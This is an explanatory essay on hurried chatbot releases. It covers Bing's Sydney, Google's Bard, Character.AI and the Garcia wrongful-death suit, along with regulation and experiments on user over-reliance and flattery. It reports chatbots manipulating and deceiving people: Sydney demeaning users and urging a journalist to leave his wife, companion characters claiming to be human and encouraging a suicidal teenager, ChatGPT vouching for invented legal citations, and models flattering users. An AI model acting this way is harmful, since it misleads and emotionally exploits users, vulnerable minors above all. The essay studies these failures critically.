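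Microsoft had already received complaints about its chatbot. It had been testing a chat feature called Sydney in India since late 2020, at first with earlier models. Fortune (2023) reported that a user in India wrote on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022 that Sydney had told her "you are irrelevant and doomed". Bloomberg (2023) found a post in which the chatbot, asked how to give feedback, replied, "I do not learn or change from your feedback. I am perfect and superior." *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* (Matsakis, 2023) described another user's demand that Microsoft remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered on the forum asked whether this was a Bing issue.

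It is less clear who at Microsoft knew about such replies. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of its web services, tweeted after the launch that Sydney had run for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", and later conceded that his team had missed some cases. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had spent months tuning its models to fix them, which would mean at least some engineers knew. The spokesperson it quoted said only that the earlier tests had informed the new product.

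OpenAI also warned Microsoft, and its warning would have been harder to miss than a forum post. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing* summarised a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to slow down. The Journal's unnamed sources said OpenAI had told Microsoft that the model needed more training and that reducing inaccurate or bizarre replies would take time.

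Microsoft has said that it and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before release, and that the board reviewed GPT-4. But the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. In 2023 Microsoft had mentioned only testing "earlier models" in India. The two accounts could both be true if Microsoft changed the model partway through the trial. If the New Yorker is right, the board was supposed to be able to block a release, but Microsoft, one of its two members, could bypass it.

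The public preview soon produced the same kind of reply. Kevin Roose of the New York Times published a long conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a series of posts to testers, Microsoft reported after a week that 71% of ratings on Bing's answers were a thumbs-up (Bloomberg gave 77%). The company also admitted that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone Microsoft had not designed. It said the likely causes were that a very long session can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model tends to mirror the user's tone. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting, so most people would not run into it.

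Ten days after launching Bing Chat, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, a turn being one question and one reply, and each user to 50 turns a day. Microsoft justified the cap by saying that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But more than a million people had access within about two weeks, and if each had held one conversation, about 10,000 conversations would have been that long. The cap was a partial rollback that Microsoft could impose at once, without retraining or withdrawing anything.

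Microsoft began to relax the cap on Bing Chat four days later, on 21 February, allowing six turns a session and 60 a day (Comeau, 2023, *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*). It said many users had asked for longer chats, and it planned to relax the cap further. Microsoft had already noticed people using Bing for "social entertainment", a purpose it had not fully envisioned, and a few sessions had lasted two hours. The people who most wanted the cap lifted may therefore have included those most likely to become attached to the chatbot, although Microsoft published nothing that would test this.

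Microsoft argued that it could not have found the problem any other way. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab", as Fortune (2023) reported. In an interview quoted by HKCERT, chief executive Satya Nadella said that Microsoft had first done a lot of work on a "safety harness", but that laboratory work alone could not fully prepare a model for real users. This argument is persuasive for uses that nobody has thought of, but much weaker for a conversation of 15 questions, which a tester can hold in an afternoon. Google's safety dialogues with LaMDA had also stopped at ten turns, so short tests were common in the field. However, users in India had already sent Microsoft the results of longer trials.

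The early launch gained Microsoft little search market share. Bing had 3.4% of the worldwide market at the end of 2023, up less than a percentage point from before the launch, according to the analytics firm StatCounter.

### Bard

Google's leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022, the same month Pichai and Dean defended caution to their staff. On 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft's event, Google announced Bard, which used LaMDA's technology. A promotional video showed Bard giving a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope. Prakash (2023), in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai said the Bard chatbot would make mistakes*, put the resulting fall in Alphabet's market value at $100 million. This must be an error, because $100 million would be a trivial change for a company of that size and Reuters reported $100 billion at the time.

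Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) gives the fullest account of what happened next, based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. In December Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, called a meeting of the group that applied the company's AI principles. Google scored its products' readiness in several categories. Products still had to score 100% on child safety, but she suggested that the usual 99% for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, could be lowered to "80, 85 percent, or something". Google therefore had numerical thresholds by then, which it had not published for LaMDA, but only some were fixed.

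About 80,000 Google employees and 10,000 outsiders tried Bard before it opened to the public, according to Prakash. One employee called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third that its advice on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed.

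In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation stating that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled it. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had "added to the list of potential risks from the reviewers" and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who chose "a limited experimental launch" with more training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

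These versions differ on whether Gennai softened the warning or strengthened it. In 2024 an anonymous former employee told Fox Business (*Former Google employee*) that Gennai had edited the reviewers' responses before passing them up. Google said this was one former employee's inaccurate view. The evaluation is not public, so the dispute remains unresolved. In either version, the reviewers concluded that Bard was unsafe to release but lacked the power to stop it. The people with that power included those responsible for the product and the business.

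Gennai's other defence was that Bard was a preview, and that demos did not typically go through these review steps. This fits Bloomberg's finding that ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary for most Google products. Some employees also thought Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. That may be true, but OpenAI had used the same comparative standard for ChatGPT, and it permits any release that is slightly safer than the last one.

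Google opened Bard on 21 March to people in the United States and Britain who joined a waiting list, and called it an "experiment". Pichai told staff that "things will go wrong".

### Launch or wait: a calculation

A small model can show how a rival's launch changes a developer's decision while the product stays exactly the same. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Let $G$ be the commercial gain from a release, $p$ the chance of a damaging failure if the developer launches now, $q$ the smaller chance after more work, and $L$ what such a failure would cost the developer. Launching now pays better if

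$$G(\text{now}) - pL > G(\text{wait}) - qL$$

Set $p = 0.10$ and $q = 0.05$, so that more work halves the risk.

| Situation | G(now) | G(wait) | L | Launch now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, no rival yet | 100 | 95 | 200 | 80 | 85 |
| Large company, rival has launched | 100 | 80 | 200 | 80 | 70 |
| Start-up, no rival yet | 100 | 95 | 50 | 95 | 92.5 |

Without a rival, the large company does better to wait, by 85 to 80. A rival's launch cuts the gain from waiting to 80, and launching then wins by 80 to 70, though users are no safer than before. A start-up has less to lose from a failure, so it launches even without a rival. Rearranging the inequality gives the loss at which a developer is indifferent:

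$$L^{*} = \frac{G(\text{now}) - G(\text{wait})}{p - q}$$

A developer waits only if its own loss is larger than a threshold, which in the example is 100 without a rival and 400 with one.

$L$ counts only the developer's losses. A diver who follows bad advice, or a driver who misses a deadline, suffers a loss that the company may never share. Suppose users also lose 300 when the product fails, bringing the combined loss to 500. With a rival in the market, launching is then worth $100 - 0.10 \times 500 = 50$ to the developer and users combined, and waiting is worth $80 - 0.05 \times 500 = 55$. Waiting is better overall, but the developer still launches because, counting only its own losses, launching is worth 80 and waiting is worth 70.

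Scott and Nadella would object to the value of $q$. If only real users can reveal a fault, more laboratory work does not reduce the risk, so $q$ equals $p$ and waiting achieves nothing. The complaints from India and the warning from OpenAI are the best reasons to think that more work would have helped in Bing's case. $G(\text{wait})$ is also open to doubt, because companies can overestimate how much they lose by being late. According to Fox Business, Pichai wrote to staff in February 2023 that some of Google's most successful products had not been first to market but had earned users' trust over time. Bard, later renamed Gemini, opened almost four months after ChatGPT, and Google remained one of the main competitors.

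### Races and cooperation

Before there was a chatbot market, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled a race in which teams can gain speed by skimping on safety and the first to finish wins. They found that adding teams can increase the danger, and so can better information about every team's progress. The model assumes a single winner and a possible catastrophe, so it only loosely fits a market in which several chatbots survive. But ChatGPT did give Google very precise information about a competitor, and Google's willingness to take risks changed within weeks.

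In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield treated safety as a collective action problem, in which companies would all be better off if they were all careful, but each has a reason to cut corners. They argued that developers are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, share the gains from cooperation and the losses if it fails, lose little by cooperating alone, and gain little by defecting.

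In the table, two large companies with $L = 200$ each prefer to wait if they expect the other to wait, by 85 to 80, and to launch if they expect the other to launch, by 80 to 70. Both outcomes are stable, but both companies prefer the first, so a promise that each trusts could be enough to keep them there. A start-up with $L = 50$ undermines this, because it gains by launching whatever the others do, and its launch changes the payoffs for everyone else. The actual launches roughly followed this order, with OpenAI first and Microsoft and Google after it. The example also suggests that an agreement between Microsoft and Google alone would not have held for long. Liability law could have done more, since it makes developers pay for some of the harm to users and so raises $L$ for start-ups too.

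Anthropic waited to release its chatbot Claude. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that it had trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead. It began to deploy Claude in 2023, once the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. By the calculation, a start-up with little to lose should have launched, so Anthropic must have considered something the calculation leaves out. It said it was concerned that showing off advanced capabilities would speed up the whole field.

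In *Decoding Intentions*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner (2023) counted Anthropic's delay as a costly signal, meaning an action that would be too damaging to take insincerely. They reasoned that by giving up revenue it could not recover later, Anthropic showed that it was willing to avoid the kind of corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to set off. Toner was still on OpenAI's board when the report appeared, and the New York Times later reported that Altman had complained to her about it.

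The argument has two weak points. Anthropic disclosed the delay only in March 2023, so competitors did not know about it during the months when it might have reassured them. If The Atlantic's account is right, OpenAI's staff heard rumours of a rival chatbot but not of the delay, and those rumours hastened ChatGPT's release. It is also uncertain how much Anthropic thought it was giving up. OpenAI's own employees guessed that ChatGPT would attract at most 100,000 people in its first week, so Anthropic's managers probably did not believe in 2022 that they were forgoing success on the scale ChatGPT achieved. The delay is decent evidence that Anthropic was willing to forgo some revenue, but it did not produce cooperation.

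### What an "experiment" label does

Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders believed the public might forgive a product's flaws if the company called it an experiment. In the calculation, forgiveness lowers the loss $L$. If a label cuts that loss from 200 to 80 for the large company without a rival, launching is worth 92 and waiting 91, so the company launches even though the chance of failure is unchanged. The labels also lowered the companies' internal standards. Agarwal found ChatGPT's risk acceptable for a research preview, and Gennai defended Bard's review on the ground that Bard was a demo.

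This could still be a fair exchange if the label made users more careful, but there are reasons to doubt that it does. A notice that covers every answer doesn't help users pick out the false ones, and checking them all would remove most of the convenience. The finding by Cheng and colleagues that an AI label lowered trust in advice but not the advice's influence supports this doubt.

Altman warned in December 2022 that people should not rely on ChatGPT for anything important, as Fortune noted, and the chatbot's start screen said it might give incorrect information. A few months later, Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research *Mata v. Avianca* and filed a brief citing decisions it had invented. He had asked the chatbot whether one of them was real, and it answered that it was. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000. This case doesn't show how often such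 warnings fail, because cases in which people heed them are rarely reported.

Warnings seem to work better inside the answer than in a banner on the start screen. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers opened with a first-person expression of doubt, participants agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers, though they still accepted some false ones. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Unlike a banner, expressions of doubt can vary from one answer to the next, provided the model can identify which of its answers are unreliable.

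The evidence that labels shift responsibility is stronger. On the day Bard opened, a security researcher asked it about the US government's antitrust case against Google, and its answer supported the government's side. A Google spokesperson told Prakash that Bard was at an early stage and could give inaccurate information "that doesn't represent Google’s views". In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused him of embezzlement. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users that the chatbot could be wrong. But the journalist had checked the claim and never believed it, so the ruling does not settle how a court would treat a user who trusted a false answer and was harmed.

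## Character.AI and the release of companion chatbots

Google had refused to release a chatbot built by Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared, their company, Character.AI, released its own chatbot to the public. Character.AI had no search business or famous name to protect, and it offered conversation with invented characters rather than a search engine's answers.

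### A chatbot as a friend

Character.AI users could type in a name, a description and some instructions, and the software would play that character in a chat. Rachel Metz (2023), in *One of the weirdest AI unicorns worth $1 billion*, reported that people had created more than 10 million characters by May 2023, including versions of Albert Einstein, Super Mario and cheese. Users could also adopt a persona, so a chat could become a shared story with no task to finish and no natural end.

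At launch, Shazeer spoke of the millions of people who felt isolated or needed someone to talk to, according to The Spokesman-Review's *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi*, a reprint of a Washington Post story. A year later, in *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (2023), he explained his choice of product to Sarah Wang of Andreessen Horowitz, which had invested in the company. He said a chatbot doctor would be slow to launch because its makers would have to be very careful about false information. "But friends you can do really fast," he said, because a friend was entertainment and making things up was "a feature".

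This reasoning addresses only over-trust in a chatbot's factual accuracy, which does less harm when the chatbot plays a cartoon character. But a companion chatbot appeals to people because they can grow fond of it, so its success brings a risk of emotional reliance. Both founders had co-authored the LaMDA paper, which warned that its safety tests could not detect whether users were becoming dependent on a chatbot.

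People also used the chatbots for more than entertainment. Metz found that a character named "Psychologist", with a stock photo of a smiling therapist, had received 30 million messages by July 2023. The founders knew early on that some people came for comfort. Within weeks of launch, they told the Post that a chatbot had helped a user through emotional struggles.

Character.AI claimed in 2023 that 3.5 million people chatted with its characters for an average of two hours a day, TIME reported. No outsider audited the figure, and an average doesn't show how long the heaviest users stayed. By then, Microsoft had limited the length of Bing Chat sessions after long ones went wrong. Character.AI instead began selling a $10 monthly subscription that let people skip the queue and get faster replies. It had raised $150 million in March 2023 without any revenue, so heavy use was the main evidence that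 the business had value.

### Safeguards at launch

A line above every chat read "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!", and an "AI" button beside each character's name served as another reminder. De Freitas compared this to the disclaimer on a film based on real events. The company had also tried to remove racial bias from the model, and it took down a Hitler character. Unlike the LaMDA team, the founders published no safety scores. Shazeer was one of the people most eager to launch, and as chief executive he had the authority to approve the launch.

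The founders' own paper had warned about anthropomorphism, a reason to doubt that the disclaimer would work. According to a later lawsuit, many characters also contradicted the disclaimer by insisting, when asked, that they were real people.

App stores rated Character.AI as suitable for children 12 and over until the summer of 2024, when the rating rose to 17. After the change, a writer for the newsletter The Deep View got into the app in about ten seconds by entering a birthday, which nobody verified. Some adult users had been asking the company to exclude minors. Others objected when it deleted characters, and one warned that people attached to the characters might hurt themselves.

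### The Garcia lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. In October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (Garcia, 2024) alleged that the defendants had released a product they knew to be dangerous and marketed it to children.

No trial has tested Garcia's allegations about her son's use of the app. He began using it in April 2023 and spent most of his time with characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen. Some of the chats were romantic or sexual. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without the Daenerys character. He paid for a subscription, withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but did not know about the app. In his last messages, he asked the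 character what it would think if he could come home right away, and it urged him to.

A filter for dangerous words would not catch that last reply on its own. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a Senate committee that her son had earlier confided suicidal thoughts and that the app had no mechanism to alert an adult. If so, a system would have needed to connect messages across a long relationship to recognise the danger. Testers who judge one reply at a time would also have missed it.

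Garcia also called the launch reckless, quoting Shazeer's remark on a podcast that he wanted to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can". The remark is consistent with Shazeer's interview with Wang. Garcia's claim that Shazeer bragged of replacing "your mom" is weaker evidence of intent, because he told Metz the same line as a joke and immediately added that the company did not want to replace anybody's mother.

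Character.AI replied that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech that users had a right to receive. It also argued that the law on defective products did not apply because the app was a service, and that the company had no legal duty to prevent the suicide. In a statement quoted by the Free Speech Center, Character.AI said it cared deeply about users' safety. Google said it did not make or distribute the app and was only an investor and a supplier of computing.

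### What the court decided

Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), an order of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. Conway therefore did not decide whether the app caused Sewell's death.

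Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others proceed. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' humanlike mannerisms, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the chats. On negligence, she held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk "by releasing Character A.I. to the public", which was enough to support a duty of care.

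Over-trust was also central to the claims against Google. Garcia cited warnings by Google researchers that people might read too much meaning into a language model's text. Conway ruled that, if Garcia's account was true, such warnings could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was distributing a defective product. The concerns behind Google's refusal to release LaMDA became possible evidence against Google. That could discourage companies from writing such concerns down, although a company that didn't look for risks might face a negligence claim instead.

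*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, a case summary by the free-speech group FIRE, called Conway's First Amendment analysis cursory. The law professor Eric Goldman argued in a blog post, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, that words strung together are plainly speech and that nobody can separate an app's design from what it expresses. This is persuasive for a character's stammer, which is part of the fiction, but less so for a missing age check or reporting button. Goldman also argued that the Constitution forbade the government to require age checks. A month later, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on certain sexual websites, which weakens his argument at least for sexual chats.

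Goldman also pointed out that later evidence might show Google or Character.AI had fixed the problems that worried Google's staff in 2021. No jury will hear that evidence if the settlement holds. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that a filing of 7 January 2026 disclosed an agreement between Garcia and all the remaining defendants, including the founders. The defendants also settled four other cases. Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle Florida mother’s lawsuit over son’s suicide* (2026) said the terms were not immediately available. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or seek to reopen the case.

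The public also lacks much of the evidence that a trial might have produced. Garcia testified that she had not been allowed to see her son's final messages in full, because the company claimed they were trade secrets.

### The end of open-ended chat for minors

By the time of the settlement, Character.AI had withdrawn its main feature, open-ended chat, from users under 18. It announced the change on 29 October 2025, to take effect by 25 November. Until then, those users could chat for up to two hours a day, with the limit shrinking over time. The starting limit equaled the average daily use that the company had publicized two years earlier.

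The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. Some concerned what teenagers might read, but others concerned how open-ended chat might affect them even if content filters worked perfectly. In citing the latter, the company accepted that the risk might lie in open-ended chat itself, which was a significant change from the founders' position. It had already tried pop-up links to a suicide helpline and a separate, more restricted model for teenagers.

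Character.AI checked ages with its own software, which estimates whether a user is an adult, and with outside services such as the identity-checking firm Persona. Estimating age from behaviour means that most adults don't have to show a document, but the software will misjudge some people, and any teenager it mistakes for an adult will still have access to open-ended chat. The company replaced open-ended chat for teenagers with "Stories", guided tales in which they choose between paths, and still let them make videos with characters. A guided story is easier to test than open-ended chat because the company controls the paths it can take.

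MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits* reported that Character.AI "barred minors from its platform in October". October was when the company announced the change, though, and minors could keep their accounts.

The ban probably cost the company less than it would have in 2023. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that minors made up less than a tenth of users, a figure based largely on the ages users had entered. The company was also facing Garcia's lawsuit, and a day before the announcement two senators had introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The ban is therefore better evidence for the effect of outside pressure than for the effect of the company's own tests.

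### Google's own character chatbot

Google had been developing a similar chatbot for young people, called "Bubble Characters". According to an internal document seen by CNBC, it had a cartoonish voice, asked users about themselves and gave relationship advice. Shin (2023), in *Google quietly scraps an A.I. chatbot ‘interesting for Gen Z,’ report says*, wrote that Google had "deprioritized" the project in a reorganisation, which usually means that Google has ended a project.

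Shin found it unclear whether child safety played any part in Google's decision not to release Bubble Characters. The decision came after Senator Michael Bennet had written to Google's chief executive, among others, about the risks of chatbots to children, but Google was also moving staff to Bard. No test results for Bubble Characters are public. Competitive pressure can lead a company to drop a product as well as rush one out, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company withheld a release for safety or for competitive reasons.

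Google also kept an interest in companion chatbots. In May 2023, two months before news of the cancellation, it agreed to supply Character.AI with cloud computing. In August 2024 it licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired both founders in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion.

### How law changes the calculation

That deal came just over five months after Sewell's death and less than three months before his mother sued. The founders were rewarded before the lawsuit began, which is one reason the threat of a lawsuit may not slow a launch. In the numerical example from the launches of 2022 and 2023, a start-up that stood to lose 50 from a failure launched at once. If liability raises that loss to 150, launching is worth $100 - 0.10 \times 150 = 85$ and waiting is worth $95 - 0.05 \times 150 = 87.5$, so the start-up waits. Once a rival has launched, the loss would have to exceed 400 to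 make the start-up wait. Rules that bind every company can help because they also hold back the rival.

Regulators have moved quickly since 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, mentioned an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, into how chatbots interact with minors. The FTC had sent orders that September to seven companies, including Character.AI, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI. California, New York and China have gone further and written rules for companion services:

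| Measure | Before offering the service | While it runs | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC inquiry, September 2025 | No new duty | Companies must report how they test for harm, approve characters, earn money from engagement and apply age limits | A study, which can lead to later cases |
| New York's companion law, in force since November 2025 | A protocol for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm and referring users to help | A notice that the companion is not human, at the start and every three hours | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
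| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | A published protocol on suicide and self-harm | A notice where users could mistake the chatbot for a person; for known minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break, and limits on sexual content; yearly reports from July 2027 | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| China's rules on human-like interaction services, in force since 15 July 2026 | In the draft of December 2025, a security assessment at launch and again when the service grows large | In the draft, a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and a human to take over when a user threatens suicide | Regulators |

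Neither American state requires a companion chatbot to pass an evaluation before release. A company must have a protocol before it offers a companion, but it need not show that the protocol works or that users don't become dependent. China's draft rules came closer, because regulators could use the assessments in them to hold up a service, although the final rules may differ in detail.

The three-hour notices also seem a weak remedy. Character.AI displayed its warning constantly, and people still used the app for hours. A reminder to take a break is more likely to help than another reminder that the character isn't real, because it addresses how long people use the app. California's extra duties apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason to avoid learning users' ages.

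There is little public evidence yet of how strictly the two states will enforce these laws. The main cases against Character.AI have relied on older law. Garcia claimed product liability and negligence, and Kentucky's attorney general, who sued the company in January 2026, relied largely on consumer protection law. *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety* (Miller, 2026) contrasts the January settlements with social media companies' choice to fight similar claims in court. A settlement can make a company more careful, but it sets no legal precedent for other developers.

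### Whether restraint only moved the product

One could argue that Google's caution achieved nothing, because its engineers Shazeer and De Freitas left and released a chatbot with fewer safeguards. Google's rules for LaMDA prohibited medical advice, but Character.AI hosted a psychologist character. Shazeer said he left because large companies saw too much "brand risk" to launch anything fun. If Google had allowed a limited release, the two might have stayed, and Google would have set the chatbot's age limit.

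But Character.AI's lack of age checks, its characters that claimed to be human and its 12+ rating did not result from Google's refusal. The company could have launched for adults only, as some of its users wanted. Google Assistant, where the founders had wanted to put LaMDA, had more than a hundred times as many users as the 3.5 million that Character.AI claimed. Google's refusal therefore probably kept an unready chatbot from a great many people, while a smaller and often younger group used one much more intensively. Replika, an older companion app, already had a following, so there would have been a market for artificial friends whatever Google did.

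Google also had some influence over the product it had declined to release. Garcia alleged that Character.AI could not have run without Google's specialised chips, and Google could have made safety a condition of supplying them, although another supplier might have sold similar capacity without conditions.

The argument is stronger against Character.AI's ban on teenage chat, because a teenager can switch apps in a minute, whereas Shazeer and De Freitas needed ten months and rare expertise to found a company. According to Nolan, xAI was offering companions by late 2025, including a highly sexualised anime character. No public figures show where Character.AI's teenage users went. If many of them moved to services that did not check their age, the ban protected them less than the company's own numbers suggest.

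## Experiments on belief in chatbot answers

Neither Google's LaMDA team nor Character.AI's founders published a measure of how readily people believed a chatbot. Researchers have since tested this in experiments with thousands of paid participants, and a developer could use most of their methods before releasing a chatbot.

### Measuring over-reliance

Over-reliance can be expressed as the probability that a user accepts an answer, given that it is wrong. Under-reliance is the probability that a user rejects an answer, given that it is right:

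$$\text{over-reliance} = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}) \qquad \text{under-reliance} = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{right})$$

A developer needs both numbers, because someone who rejects everything has no over-reliance and gets no use out of the chatbot. The calibration gap compares what users believe with how accurate the answers are:

$$\text{calibration gap} = \text{users' mean confidence} - \text{share of answers that are right}$$

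Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 70 are right. Users say they are 85% confident on average, and they accept or reject the answers as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 24 | 6 | 30 |

The calibration gap is 85 − 70 = 15 points. Over-reliance is 24/30, or 80%, and under-reliance is 7/70, or 10%.

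The gap between users' mean confidence and the accuracy of the answers can be zero even when users are overconfident in some answers and underconfident in others. Suppose users are 95% confident in half of the answers and 45% confident in the other half, but 70% of each half are right. Their mean confidence is 70%, which matches the accuracy. Researchers therefore often use the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the size of the mismatch in each group, giving 25 points in this example.

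Another common measure is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that the user was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Long explanations and confident readers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that chatbot answers were correct. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with an explanation. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions (the researchers mostly call this model GPT-4o, but specify GPT-4o mini in their methods section).

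The researchers also extracted each model's own confidence, which users normally never see. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability that the model assigns to the option it picks. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and took the probability it gave to "true". The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o mini. People who read the models' ordinary explanations managed only 0.59 to 0.60. The models therefore held useful information about which answers were doubtful, but little of it reached the reader. (Steyvers and colleagues use "calibration gap" for this kind of difference between people and model, rather than for confidence minus accuracy.)

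For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. The explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest replies gave only the answer and the expression of confidence. People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than none. But long explanations did not help them spot errors. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, which the researchers treat as no real difference.

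One possible reason models write such convincing explanations for doubtful answers is that raters prefer long replies, as OpenAI noted when it launched ChatGPT. Steyvers and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that a model that has already committed to an answer may generate whatever text best fits it.

Deferring to the model was often sensible. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Even high over-reliance can be the best option for someone who knows little about the subject and can't look anything up. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were no better at judging the model's answers.

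The size of the overconfidence probably does not carry over to everyday use. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so they got only 50 to 63% right. Anyone used to a more reliable chatbot would have overestimated their accuracy. The comparison between people and models is safer because it used the same questions for both. All three models are now old, and the paper does not include experiments on newer ones.

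### Flattering advice

Cheng and colleagues studied advice on personal conflicts, where there is usually no answer to look up. In two of their experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from Reddit. In each dispute, Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read either an approving or a disapproving reply, then rated how right they thought they were.

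Cheng and colleagues found that the approving reply raised this rating by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other. It also reduced people's willingness to apologise or put things right, by 28% and 21% respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read a disapproving one. The effects were smaller in the eight-round live chats about people's own conflicts, where the rating rose by 25% and willingness to make amends fell by 10%.

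Participants preferred the flattering model and trusted it more, by 6 to 8% for competence and 6 to 9% for integrity. Flattery distorted people's judgement more if they thought their adviser was objective.

These results do not quite measure over-reliance as defined above. Only the Reddit disputes have a verdict to compare with. For the live chats, the researchers looked for ambiguous conflicts, and nobody knows who was in the right. The disapproving chatbot was also extreme. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues say they instructed it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". No group went without a chatbot, so some of the difference may come from harsh criticism lowering people's opinion of themselves. The experiments do show that a chatbot's stance can shift a person's view of their own conduct after one conversation, but not which reply had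 more effect.

The tests of the models also have limits. For the Reddit posts, the researchers made each model output only a verdict of guilty or not guilty, which isn't how people use a chatbot. For general advice questions, they counted only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved of the user's actions, which left a median of 885 replies per model out of 3,027. The researchers also tried various ways of counting the other replies, and models still endorsed users far more than humans did.

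The newest of the 11 models was GPT-5, and the testing ended in August 2025. The participants saw only replies based on GPT-4o, and the GPT-4o version used for the Reddit replies predated the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Neither version of the paper tests how people respond to flattery from a later model.

### Warmth and error rates

Ibrahim and colleagues studied how often warm models are wrong, but not whether people believe them. They used 3,667 rewritten chatbot replies to retrain five models: two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o.

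Ibrahim and colleagues found that the rate of wrong answers rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. It rose by 8.6 points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task.

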